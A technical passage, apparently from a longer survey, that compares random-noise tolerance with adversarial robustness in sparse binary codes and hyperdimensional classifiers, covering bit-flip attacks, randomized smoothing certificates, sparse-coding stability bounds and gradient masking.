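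The bits of a weight also differ in importance, whereas every on bit in a sparse binary code adds the same amount to an overlap. The leading bit of an 8-bit weight counts 128 times as much as the last one. The effect of a flip also depends on its layer. In the VGG16 classifier, Rakin and colleagues found that 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10 percent, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85 percent. They attribute the difference to errors growing as they pass through later layers. The weight experiments are therefore good evidence that a trained network can tolerate random flips and still fail after a few chosen ones, but they don't measure how many flips an activation code can withstand.

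Weight sparsity gives this kind of attacker an additional target. To save space, a network with few non-zero weights may store only those weights, each with coordinates that record which units it connects. Lee and Chandrakasan's *SparseBFA* searches for the coordinate bit whose flip raises the loss most. Flipping that bit leaves the weight's value unchanged but moves the connection elsewhere in the network.

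### Attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers

Hyperdimensional classifiers are a closer match for the worked example because they compare whole codes. Such a classifier turns each input into a vector, typically of 10,000 bits, stores one vector for each class, and returns the class whose vector is nearest to the input's. A major reason for using these classifiers is that they tolerate random bit errors. Attacks on them can therefore test whether noise tolerance brings resistance to attacks, but they provide little evidence about sparsity because most of these classifiers use dense vectors.

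In *Adaptive Neural Recovery for Highly Robust Brain-like Representation*, Poduval, Ni and colleagues (2022) flipped bits in a hyperdimensional classifier's stored class vectors and in a deep network's weights, then compared the damage. With 12 percent of the bits flipped, the hyperdimensional classifier lost 3.2 percent of its accuracy to random flips and 3.3 percent to "targeted" ones. The deep network lost 29.6 percent to random flips and 80.0 percent to targeted ones.

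In these figures, "targeted" means that the errors hit the most significant bits of each stored number. Such errors harm a network with 8-bit weights. But all bits in a binary class vector are equally significant, so the targeted flips amount to another random sample, and the figures don't show resistance to chosen flips.

An attacker could instead choose bits that distinguish one class from another. In a model with ten classes and 10,000 bits per class, 12 percent of the bits is 12,000. Two unrelated class vectors differ in about 5,000 places, so flipping those bits in both vectors would swap the two classes with about 10,000 flips. If the classes are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate on each, it would lose about a fifth of its correct answers. More similar class vectors would take fewer flips to swap. A more sophisticated attack might do more damage with the same number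 of flips.

Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, attacked such a system through its input. Their classifier takes 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It combines a random vector for each pixel's position with a vector for the pixel's brightness, adds up the 784 results and takes a majority vote for each of the 10,000 bits. The vectors for neighbouring brightness levels differ in only about 20 bits.

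The attacker can see the distance from the image's code to each class vector, but can't see the codes or the encoder. A genetic algorithm starts from six noisy copies of the image and scores them by how close they come to changing the classifier's answer and how little they alter the image. It combines and mutates the better copies, mainly changing pixels on or near the digit. Once the classifier misclassifies a copy, the algorithm moves each altered pixel as far back towards its original value as it can while keeping the copy misclassified.

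When tied votes were always settled the same way, the attack fooled the classifier on 78 percent of the images it had labelled correctly. In one example, changing nine pixels made the classifier label a 6 as a 2. Yang and Ren conclude that robustness to bit errors in hardware does not imply robustness to adversarial inputs.

However, nine pixels was an unusually small change. Ma, Zhang and Jiao (2023), in *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors*, put the median at around 100, or about an eighth of the image. The classifier was also weak, as it almost always got about 15 percent of the test images wrong without any attack. The result shows that noise tolerance does not guarantee attack resistance, but a better hyperdimensional classifier might be harder to fool.

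Results for attacks on other kinds of input are mixed. Ma and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded up to 85.7 percent of the time against a classifier of spoken letters. In tests on text, hyperdimensional models withstood changes to individual characters better than neural networks did, but were more vulnerable to substituted words.

Barkam, Jeon and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence in favour of hyperdimensional classifiers in *Comprehensive Analysis of Hyperdimensional Computing against Gradient Based Attacks*. They ran three gradient-based attacks on a hyperdimensional classifier and on a three-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images. On handwritten digits, with perturbations of the same size, the hyperdimensional classifier was 11, 20 and 57 percentage points more accurate under the three attacks.

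Barkam and colleagues attribute the advantage to their encoder, which passes the input through periodic functions (sines and cosines) and so makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The advantage may therefore reflect gradient masking, in which damaging inputs remain nearby but gradients no longer lead to them. All three attacks in the comparison relied on gradients. A gradient-free search like Yang and Ren's could help show whether the encoder removed the damaging inputs or only made them harder to find with gradients.

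## What tolerance of random noise guarantees against chosen changes

For codes made of bits, we can calculate the gap between random and chosen damage by counting. Most networks take continuous inputs, such as pixel values, for which the gap follows from geometry. The same geometry determines how much robustness to chosen changes corresponds to a given amount of robustness to random noise.

### A flat decision boundary

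A decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Suppose the boundary is flat near an input x and lies at a distance r from x. The shortest change that alters the label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length r.

Now add Gaussian noise to x, with an independent, normally distributed change of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects the label. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are, so

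```
P(error) = Φ(−r/σ)
```

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The noise as a whole is much longer. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, which makes its length close to σ√d. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect.

When the error rate is 16 percent, r equals σ, and the noise is √d times longer than the shortest damaging change. For any other error rate μ, the distance is r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. These are the values for d = 3,072, the size of a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels:

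| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 |

So noise tolerance brings some resistance to chosen changes, but even a large drop in the error rate adds comparatively little. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to one in a billion, a factor of ten million, makes the boundary only 2.6 times as far away.

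### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d gap still holds if the boundary curves gently enough. They compared the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary with the distance one has to travel in a random direction before the label changes.

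They also considered an attacker with partial control, who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. To do damage, that change has to be about √(d/m) times longer than the shortest damaging one. If the attacker controls 1 percent of the dimensions, the factor is about 10. For the ImageNet photographs in their tests, the factor falls from about 400 when m is 1 to roughly 120 when m is 10.

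Their curvature condition uses the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. For m = d/100, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The proof therefore covers only boundaries that are very nearly flat on the scale of an attack.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers of the time, using 1,000 inputs for each. In subspaces with 1% to 25% of all dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed boundaries that were almost straight except where several classes met, though the team did not measure the curvature itself.

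### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relationship in the opposite direction, starting from the errors that image classifiers make on noisy images. If the boundary is roughly flat, those errors imply that adversarial examples lie close to the clean image, without assuming anything strange about the boundary.

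To test this, they found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1 percent of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, that error should be 2.33σ away. For most test images, the measured distance was close to this prediction, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for networks trained with and without noise. The largest deviation came from a network that had adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set. Its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

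In one example, noise with a typical length of 31 led an ImageNet network to label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1 percent of the time. The flat-boundary formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can overstate the safety margin by a factor of about ten.

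Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise around x causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The theorem does not limit how far x itself is from an error. Suppose a classifier with d = 3,072 errs only on inputs more than 57σ from x. About 1 percent of noisy copies fall beyond that distance, and a typical noisy copy is less than 2σ from an error, but x is 57σ from one. Errors in noise therefore make nearby adversarial examples likely for networks with nearly flat boundaries, but do not guarantee them.

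Tolerance of random noise also doesn't guarantee tolerance of chosen changes, because a classifier could be wrong in a small region right next to the input x that random noise would practically never hit.

Ford and colleagues found an exception in an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. It resisted small adversarial changes to each pixel, apparently because it had learned to threshold the pixels, which removes such changes. Yet under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2 percent accurate, while an ordinarily trained network was 96.9 percent accurate. Sparse binary encoders also apply thresholds, so they too could plausibly resist small adversarial changes but tolerate random noise less well.

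Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give another reason to distinguish ordinary test errors from adversarial errors. On a controlled image task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, where the images were also harder for people, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Still, confining the attack to realistic images removed 90 percent of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

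Noise tests can also help expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness other researchers had already traced to gradient masking, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A sparse network that does better in noise has passed this check, which is mild evidence in its favour but doesn't replace testing it against attacks.

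### Turning noise tolerance into a proof

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained a guarantee by changing the classifier. Take any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

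```
R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)
```

The proof considers the worst case for f. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. We know only that f gives the right answer on a share p of the old cloud. Of all the functions that do so, the least accurate on the new cloud makes its mistakes at the points that are most common in the new cloud relative to the old one, which lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

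This brings back the flat boundary, now at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by the length of δ, written |δ|, so f is right on the new cloud with probability

```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )
```

This is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than R. Any other f with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for every network. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, because the least favourable f fails just beyond R.

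For example, let σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and d = 3,072, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. The noise has a length of about 27.7, 24 times the radius. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over the image can move each value by 0.021, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The guarantee requires f to be right on 99 percent of images in which the noise typically moves each value by about half of the full range. A network trained only on clean images usually can't do this, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy ones.

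Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, so R is at most 3.8σ.

Their results on ImageNet show how much accuracy the guarantee costs. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius:

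| Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Images both correct and certified | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The guarantee covers the voting classifier g, not the network f. Doing well in a noise test doesn't certify a network, because a single run of f on an attacked input can still go wrong. To use the guarantee, the system has to add noise and take a vote every time it makes a prediction.

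The formula also needs p for one particular image, so average accuracy in noise is the wrong number to put into it. An average of 95 percent could mean that f is right on 95 percent of the noisy copies of every image, which gives each image a radius of 1.64σ, or that f is always right on 95 percent of the images and always wrong on the rest.

### Guarantees for bits

The same method works for binary inputs if the noise flips bits. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact guarantee when every bit flips with the same probability. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the winning class needs more than 87.5 percent of the votes to guarantee that one chosen flip cannot change the answer. The threshold rises to 96.9 percent for two flips and 99.2 percent for three. These thresholds do not depend on the number of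 bits in the input.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits whose 784 pixels were either black or white. On average, they could guarantee the correct answer against 3.456 flipped pixels. They certified 92.1 percent of the images against one flip, 77.4 percent against two and 9.7 percent against seven. They also tried every possible change of one or two pixels, and found that the smoothed classifier withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4 percent of the images and all two-pixel changes on 92.6 percent. The certificate understates the classifier's robustness at two flips because it uses only the votes.

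An attacker needs 41 flips for the two codes from the earlier calculation. This certificate would cover up to 21 flips if the error rate under 20 percent noise were known exactly, but only nine with 100,000 sampled votes, all of them correct.

A single flip rate suits dense data better than sparse data. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper has 2,879 bits that record which words occur in its abstract, and only 1.76 percent of them, about 51 per paper, are on. Flipping every bit with 10 percent probability would add about 283 false words to each paper, far more than the 51 or so real ones.

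They therefore gave the noise two rates, one for turning on bits off and another for turning off bits on. With rates of 60 percent and 1 percent, a typical paper loses about 30 of its words and gains about 28 false ones. A graph neural network, which classifies each paper from its own words and those of the papers it is linked to, can still work with that. These are the average numbers of changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for such a network:

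| Chance of deleting an on bit | Chance of adding a bit | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Each figure applies to an attacker who makes only that kind of change. The attacker may alter the words of any paper in the network, including the neighbours of the paper being classified.

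Deletions are easier to certify than additions, and the case where noise only deletes bits shows why. Let q be the chance of deleting each on bit, and suppose an attacker deletes r chosen bits from x. The noisy copies of the attacked input look exactly like those noisy copies of x in which the noise happened to delete the same r bits. These make up a share q^r of all noisy copies of x. Even if every mistake that f makes falls within this share, f is still right on most of it as long as

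```
1 − p < q^r / 2
```

With q = 0.8 and p = 0.99, the smoothed classifier withstands any 17 deletions.

If the attacker adds r bits instead, at least one of them usually survives the noise. No noisy copy of x contains that bit, so the votes around x can't be used to predict how f would respond. They apply only to noisy copies of the attacked input in which the noise deletes all r added bits, so the guarantee requires p × q^r to exceed one half. With the same q and p, that allows only three additions, and even unanimous votes would not allow a fourth.

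Sparsity helps here because it makes it practical to delete most of the on bits at random while adding very few false ones. This advantage depends on noise that keeps the data sparse, just as a sparse code's noise tolerance depends on a limit on the number of on bits. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) went further by giving each bit its own flip rate.

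### Smoothing in 2026

The main obstacle to smoothing is still the amount of computation it requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying one input typically takes tens of thousands of runs of the network, and that useful certificates often require training on noisy data, which can lower accuracy on clean inputs. Its method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it gave stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per input, and it ran up to 494 times faster on small devices. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also looks for ways to produce certificates with less computation.

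Researchers have extended smoothing beyond images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) applies it to attackers who tamper with training data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that looks for intrusions in network traffic. In every test of that model, measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure leaves out inputs the system got wrong without an attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger ones might narrow it.

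### Noise on the input and noise on the code

All of these guarantees cover only changes made where the noise was added. If the votes came from adding noise to the pixels, the certificate covers changes to the pixels, but if the noise was added to a hidden code, it covers changes to that code and not an attacker's changes to the pixels.

A certificate for the code can still protect the input if the encoder limits how far an input change can move the code. If an input change of length s never moves the code by more than L × s, a certified radius of R in the code guarantees a radius of R/L in the input. With R = 1.16 and L = 50, the input radius is 0.023. A certificate for r flips in a binary code protects the input if no input change within the attacker's budget flips more than r bits. An encoder has no finite L if an arbitrarily small input change can make two units swap places, as can happen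 near a tie in k-winners-take-all.

No such limit is needed if the noise is added to the input, because the proof holds for any network. But a dense network with the same p then gets the same guarantee. Sparse layers would improve the guarantee only by making the network's answers more consistent when its inputs are noisy.

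## How a small input change reaches the sparse code

An attacker who alters an image can't flip code bits one by one, because each pixel affects many bits and the encoder's weights determine how those bits change together. Random noise on the code is therefore a poor model of an attack on the input. Thomas and colleagues point out that a code's tolerance of corruption doesn't imply any particular tolerance of input noise, because tolerance of input noise depends on the encoder.

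### One change moves many bits

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses a single-layer encoder in which bit j turns on when its pre-activation, the weighted sum w_j·x, exceeds a threshold t. There are d = 784 inputs, and each weight is independently +1/28 or −1/28 with equal probability, so each bit's weight vector has length 1 (28² = 784). The attacker knows the weights and can change each input by up to ε. The calculation ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

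Random noise adds +ε or −ε to each of the 784 inputs. Each change moves a pre-activation up or down by ε/28, and most of these movements cancel, leaving a typical shift of about ε. The shifts of two different bits are nearly uncorrelated, because their correlation is w_i·w_j, which is typically about 1/28 in size.

To raise a single bit, an attacker gives each input change the same sign as the bit's weight on that input. The contributions then all add up without cancelling, so the shift is 784 × ε/28 = 28ε, or ε√d for d inputs.

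Moving 80 bits at once is harder, because a pixel change that helps with one bit often hurts with another. For each input, the attacker adds up the 80 weights, reversing the sign for every bit that should go down. The sum is typically about 0.8 × √80/28, or 0.25, in size. (The factor 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal variable.) The attacker moves that input by ε in the direction of the sum. Over all 784 inputs, the wanted shifts add up to about 200ε, or 2.5ε for each of the 80 bits. For m bits, when m is more than a few, this becomes

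```
average shift per bit ≈ 0.8 ε √(d/m)
```

No other change within the budget gives a higher average.

| Change to the input | Shift of each targeted bit, d = 784 |
| --- | --- |
| Random | about ε, up or down |
| Aimed at 1 bit | 28ε |
| Aimed at 40 bits | 3.5ε |
| Aimed at 80 bits | 2.5ε |
| Aimed at 1,000 bits | 0.7ε |

The two sparse codes in the earlier example, with 40 on bits each, differed in 80 positions. Two dense codes of 2,048 bits differ in about 1,000, so an attacker can push each differing bit more than three times as far in the sparse code as in the dense code.

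Individual bits vary around these averages by about ε, as they do under random noise, but the attack also adds a common push in the damaging direction. Averaged over 80 deciding bits, noise produces a net push of about 0.11ε because the separate shifts mostly cancel, so the attack is about 22 times as effective. The ratio is 0.8√d for any number of deciding bits. This is the √d gap again, slightly reduced because the budget limits each pixel separately.

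These figures depend on the weights being random. Training may make the rows of the deciding bits more similar, in which case their weights cancel less and the attacker can shift those bits further. If the rows are identical, each of those bits shifts by 28ε.

### Crossing the threshold

A shift in a bit's pre-activation changes the bit only if the pre-activation crosses the threshold t. If the pre-activation is 0.05 above t, a downward shift of 0.04 has no effect, but a shift of 0.06 is magnified into a full change from 1 to 0. The effect on the code therefore depends on how far the pre-activations are from t.

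For an encoder with 2,048 bits and an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.3, the pre-activations are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.62 turns on about 40 bits. These bits exceed the threshold by only 0.11 on average because they come from the thin upper tail of the distribution.

With ε = 0.1, random noise turns off about nine of the 40. A detector with a match threshold of θ = 20 still recognises the image easily. An attack aimed at the 40 on bits lowers each by about 0.35 on average and turns off about 38, so the detector misses the image. (This treats the 40 rows as unrelated. In fact they all point slightly towards the image, which makes the attack a little stronger.)

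Producing a particular wrong code is harder. The bits of an unrelated target code start on average 0.62 below the threshold, and an attack aimed at all 80 deciding positions shifts them by only about 0.25. The attack turns off about 34 of the original code's on bits but turns on only about four of the target's, so the damaged code still shares slightly more bits with the original than with the target. A somewhat larger budget, or a target that already shares some bits with the original, would change that.

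In a dense code with its threshold at zero, the bits lie farther from the threshold, 0.24 on average. An attack aimed at 1,000 of them shifts each by about 0.07, so most keep their values. The sparse code is easier to damage here because fewer bits decide the outcome and its on bits lie close to the threshold.

Thomas and colleagues show that, for random encoders with a threshold at zero, the expected share of bits that differ between the codes of two inputs is exactly the angle between those inputs divided by 180 degrees. Noise of ±0.1 turns the example image by about 18 degrees and so flips about a tenth of the bits. The theorem assumes that the weights are drawn at random after the two inputs are fixed. An attacker who reads the weights before choosing the second input can flip more bits with a change of the same size.

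### What sparse weights change

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can shift the weighted sum behind one bit by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its row (the sum of the absolute values of its weights). *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) uses this to explain why classifiers with many inputs are so fragile. If the weights keep their typical size as inputs are added, the ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and so does the damage from a fixed change per pixel.

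Weight sparsity can reduce this norm. A row of Euclidean length 1 with s equal non-zero weights has an ℓ1 norm of √s. If only 78 of the 784 weights are non-zero, the largest possible shift falls from 28ε to 8.8ε.

Whether sparse weights help depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can shift a bit's pre-activation by up to the length of the input change times the length of the row. Sparse weights don't reduce this limit, because the row has length 1 however many of its weights are zero. They are a disadvantage against an attacker who changes a single pixel, because each remaining weight is larger. Turning one black pixel white shifts the dense row's pre-activation by 0.036 and the sparse row's by 0.11.

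Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, found the same difference in linear classifiers. They proved that an upper limit on accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack falls as the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows, while the average ℓ2 distance to an error depends on the ℓ2 norm. They trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. The pruned classifiers tended to be more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.1, but the average ℓ2 change needed to cause an error fell slightly in the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001. In networks with hidden layers, moderate pruning helped against both kinds of attack, although the ℓ∞ attacks took only one gradient step and may have missed many errors.

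Sparse weights also lose most of their advantage under an ℓ∞ budget when the attacker targets many bits together. In the random encoder, with 80 rows of 78 non-zero weights each, about eight rows overlap at any one pixel. The sums behind the attack are therefore almost as large as before, and the average shift is still about 2.5ε. Even with ten non-zero weights per row, it would be about 2.1ε. Sparse weights thus protect a single bit much better than a whole code, unless the rows use separate parts of the image.

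Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give exact conditions for a linear classifier with weights u on top of a feature matrix W. The label cannot change as long as the score's distance from the decision threshold exceeds

```
ε × (ℓ1 norm of Wᵀu)    for an ℓ∞ budget
ε × (ℓ2 norm of Wᵀu)    for an ℓ2 budget
```

Their claim that a sparse W shrinks the relevant norms is plausible for ℓ∞. It does not follow for ℓ2, because their set-up fixes the length of every row at 1. The dense alternative, ordinary principal component analysis, uses rows of length 1 at right angles to each other. Such a matrix never lengthens an input change, so its worst-case factor is 1, and a sparse matrix with rows of length 1 can't have a smaller one.

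### Keeping the k largest

A layer that keeps its k most active units sets its cutoff between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations, so the cutoff moves with the input. One clear advantage over a fixed threshold is that dimming the whole image doesn't change which units are active if the units have no bias terms. Dimming scales all pre-activations down by the same factor, which preserves their ranking but could turn off every bit under a fixed threshold.

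Near the cutoff, however, the ranking is unstable. In the example with 2,048 units and k = 40, neighbouring pre-activations around the 40th place are about 0.003 apart. An attacker can swap the 40th and 41st units by changing each pixel by about 0.0001, or 3 percent of one brightness step. One swap does little harm to a code with 40 on bits, but larger pixel changes can cause many swaps.

With ε = 0.1, noise replaces about 12 of the 40 winners, while an attack aimed at them replaces all but one or two. The cutoff hardly moves because other units take their places. Keeping exactly 40 units on therefore limits the number of false bits, as the counting argument requires, but doesn't ensure that the right units stay on.

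Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately use this instability. Their winning units keep their values instead of becoming ones. When one unit replaces another among the winners, the next layer suddenly loses the first unit's contribution and gains the second's, so the network's output jumps. Under ReLU, the common rule that replaces negative values with zero, a unit that turns on starts from zero and causes no such jump. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough random layer, any input change with a large enough part perpendicular to the input will, with high probability, alter the set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller that part can be. They also find that the jumps grow as the share of active units shrinks.

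They aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated" by breaking up the gradients that attackers follow. This is almost the opposite of the hope behind sparse codes, that the same units stay active when the input changes a little.

### Margins that keep a code stable

Several theorems state when the set of active units does stay the same, and all of them require a gap between the units in use and the rest. The simplest comes from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. They describe an image as a combination of fixed patterns at right angles to each other, such as wavelets, and keep the K largest coefficients. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a coefficient by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its pattern. If the image uses exactly K patterns, the other coefficients start at zero, and the same K survive as long as

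```
smallest kept coefficient > 2 ε × (largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern)
```

The factor of 2 allows for a kept coefficient falling while a dropped one rises. The threshold is lower for compact patterns. With ε = 0.1 and patterns of length 1, the smallest kept coefficient must exceed 0.8 if the patterns are spread evenly over 16 pixels, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 4, and 5.6 if they are spread evenly over 784 pixels. Real images also use more than K patterns to some extent, which narrows the gap between kept and dropped coefficients.

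Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a result for encoders whose patterns, called atoms, need not be at right angles. The encoder looks for a code z that rebuilds the input from a dictionary D of atoms while using few of them. It minimises

```
½ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)
```

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and a larger λ makes the code sparser. At the minimum, every atom in use has a correlation of exactly λ, in absolute value, with the part of the input that the code fails to rebuild. An unused atom has a correlation of at most λ, and the shortfall measures how far it is from coming into use. To get the "encoder gap", τ_s, set aside the s atoms with the smallest shortfalls and take the smallest shortfall among the rest.

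If τ_s is more than twice an ℓ2 budget ε, no input change within the budget can move the code by more than

```
ε / √(1 − η_s)
```

Here η_s, which must be below 1, measures how much combinations of s atoms can distort lengths. It is zero when the atoms are at right angles to each other and grows as they become more similar. The prediction of a linear classifier on top of the code does not change if ε is also no larger than ρ√(1 − η_s)/c, where ρ is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes.

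If τ_s = 0.1, η_s = 0.36, ρ = 0.5 and c = 2, the gap allows changes of length up to 0.05, while the classifier's lead would allow 0.2, so the stability of the code sets the limit. The gap cannot exceed λ, so the guarantee cannot cover changes longer than λ/2.

Sulam and colleagues trained models with 256 atoms on handwritten digits, using λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, so the largest possible radii were 0.1 and 0.15. Their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, so the guarantee covers changes of at most 10% or 15% of the maximum input length. On 200 test digits, their method certified roughly as many correct answers as randomised smoothing did, without adding noise or taking votes. The larger λ allowed larger radii but left less detail in the code for the classifier.

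Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the approach to ordinary ReLU networks. A unit with weights w and bias b that is off at x stays off for every input change shorter than

```
|w·x + b| / ‖w‖
```

Each inactive unit is some distance from turning on. We pick a group of inactive units and take the smallest of their distances as a radius. Within that radius the whole group stays off, so the layer behaves exactly like a smaller layer without those units. The smaller layer usually has a lower worst-case magnification, which gives a stronger guarantee that the label won't change. A larger group lowers the magnification further but also reduces the radius, so the method searches for the best compromise. In deeper layers, we divide the allowed radius by the magnification of the layers before them.

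Muthukumar and Sulam trained a network on handwritten digits in which at most half of the units in each layer were active on any test image. They report that bounds of this kind are typically two to three times tighter than bounds that ignore inactivity. For an ℓ∞ budget, the same formula holds with the ℓ1 norm of w in place of its length. A unit 0.62 below its threshold then stays inactive under changes of up to 0.022 per pixel if its row is dense, and up to 0.07 if only 78 weights are non-zero.

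The method can leave a unit that is nearly on out of the group, because ReLU raises its output gradually from zero. It can't do this with a binary code, where a bit that crosses its threshold changes completely. But a binary code can still match after losing some bits, so counting the bits an attacker could flip individually also gives a guarantee. In the example with θ = 20, the code still matches if no more than 20 of its 40 on bits can be flipped this way. Half of them lie within about 0.08 of the threshold, and the attacker can move any one of them by 28ε, so the match is certain only for ε up to 0.003, less than one brightness step.

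This limit is cautious because it assumes the attacker can move every bit by its individual maximum at the same time. The attack aimed at all 40 bits needs an ε of about 0.02, or five to six brightness steps, to turn off half of them, while random noise of that size turns off about three bits.

### Why a zero gradient is not evidence of robustness

A binary threshold is a step function. Its output is constant on each side of the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then zero for almost every image.

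In this case, projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the budget, computes a gradient of zero and stays where it is, so it only tests the network against random noise. A high score on this test doesn't show that the network can resist the attack that turned off 38 of 40 bits. That attack still works because it uses the gradients of the pre-activations, which are the rows of weights, and doesn't need the derivative of the step.

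Anyone who trains such an encoder by gradient descent has to get around the same obstacle. A common solution comes from spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) keeps the activations strictly binary but, when computing gradients, replaces the derivative of the step with a smooth curve:

```
α / ( 2 [ 1 + (π α u / 2)² ] )
```

Here u is the distance from the threshold and α sets how narrow the curve is. With α = 2, the substitute slope is 1 at the threshold and about 0.29 at a distance of 0.5. The training procedure can therefore use the slope to identify units that are close to switching. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists rectangular, triangular and exponential curves that serve the same purpose. Attackers can also use these substitutes, which are one of the standard ways to attack layers without useful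 gradients.

Gradients can also be sparse. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the ratio of adversarial to random vulnerability in spiking networks is proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the input gradient. The geometry is the same as for sparse weights, where few non-zero entries mean a small ℓ1 norm. The paper suggests that sparse gradients weaken gradient-based attacks and so contribute to the measured robustness, though with some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

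The comparison with sparse weights holds only while the same entries of the gradient stay at zero. A zero may mean only that the pixel needs a slightly larger change before it has an effect. The same paper gives the example of max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. Max pooling sends gradients only to the position of the largest value, but if an attacker raises a neighbour above that value, the gradient goes to the neighbour instead.

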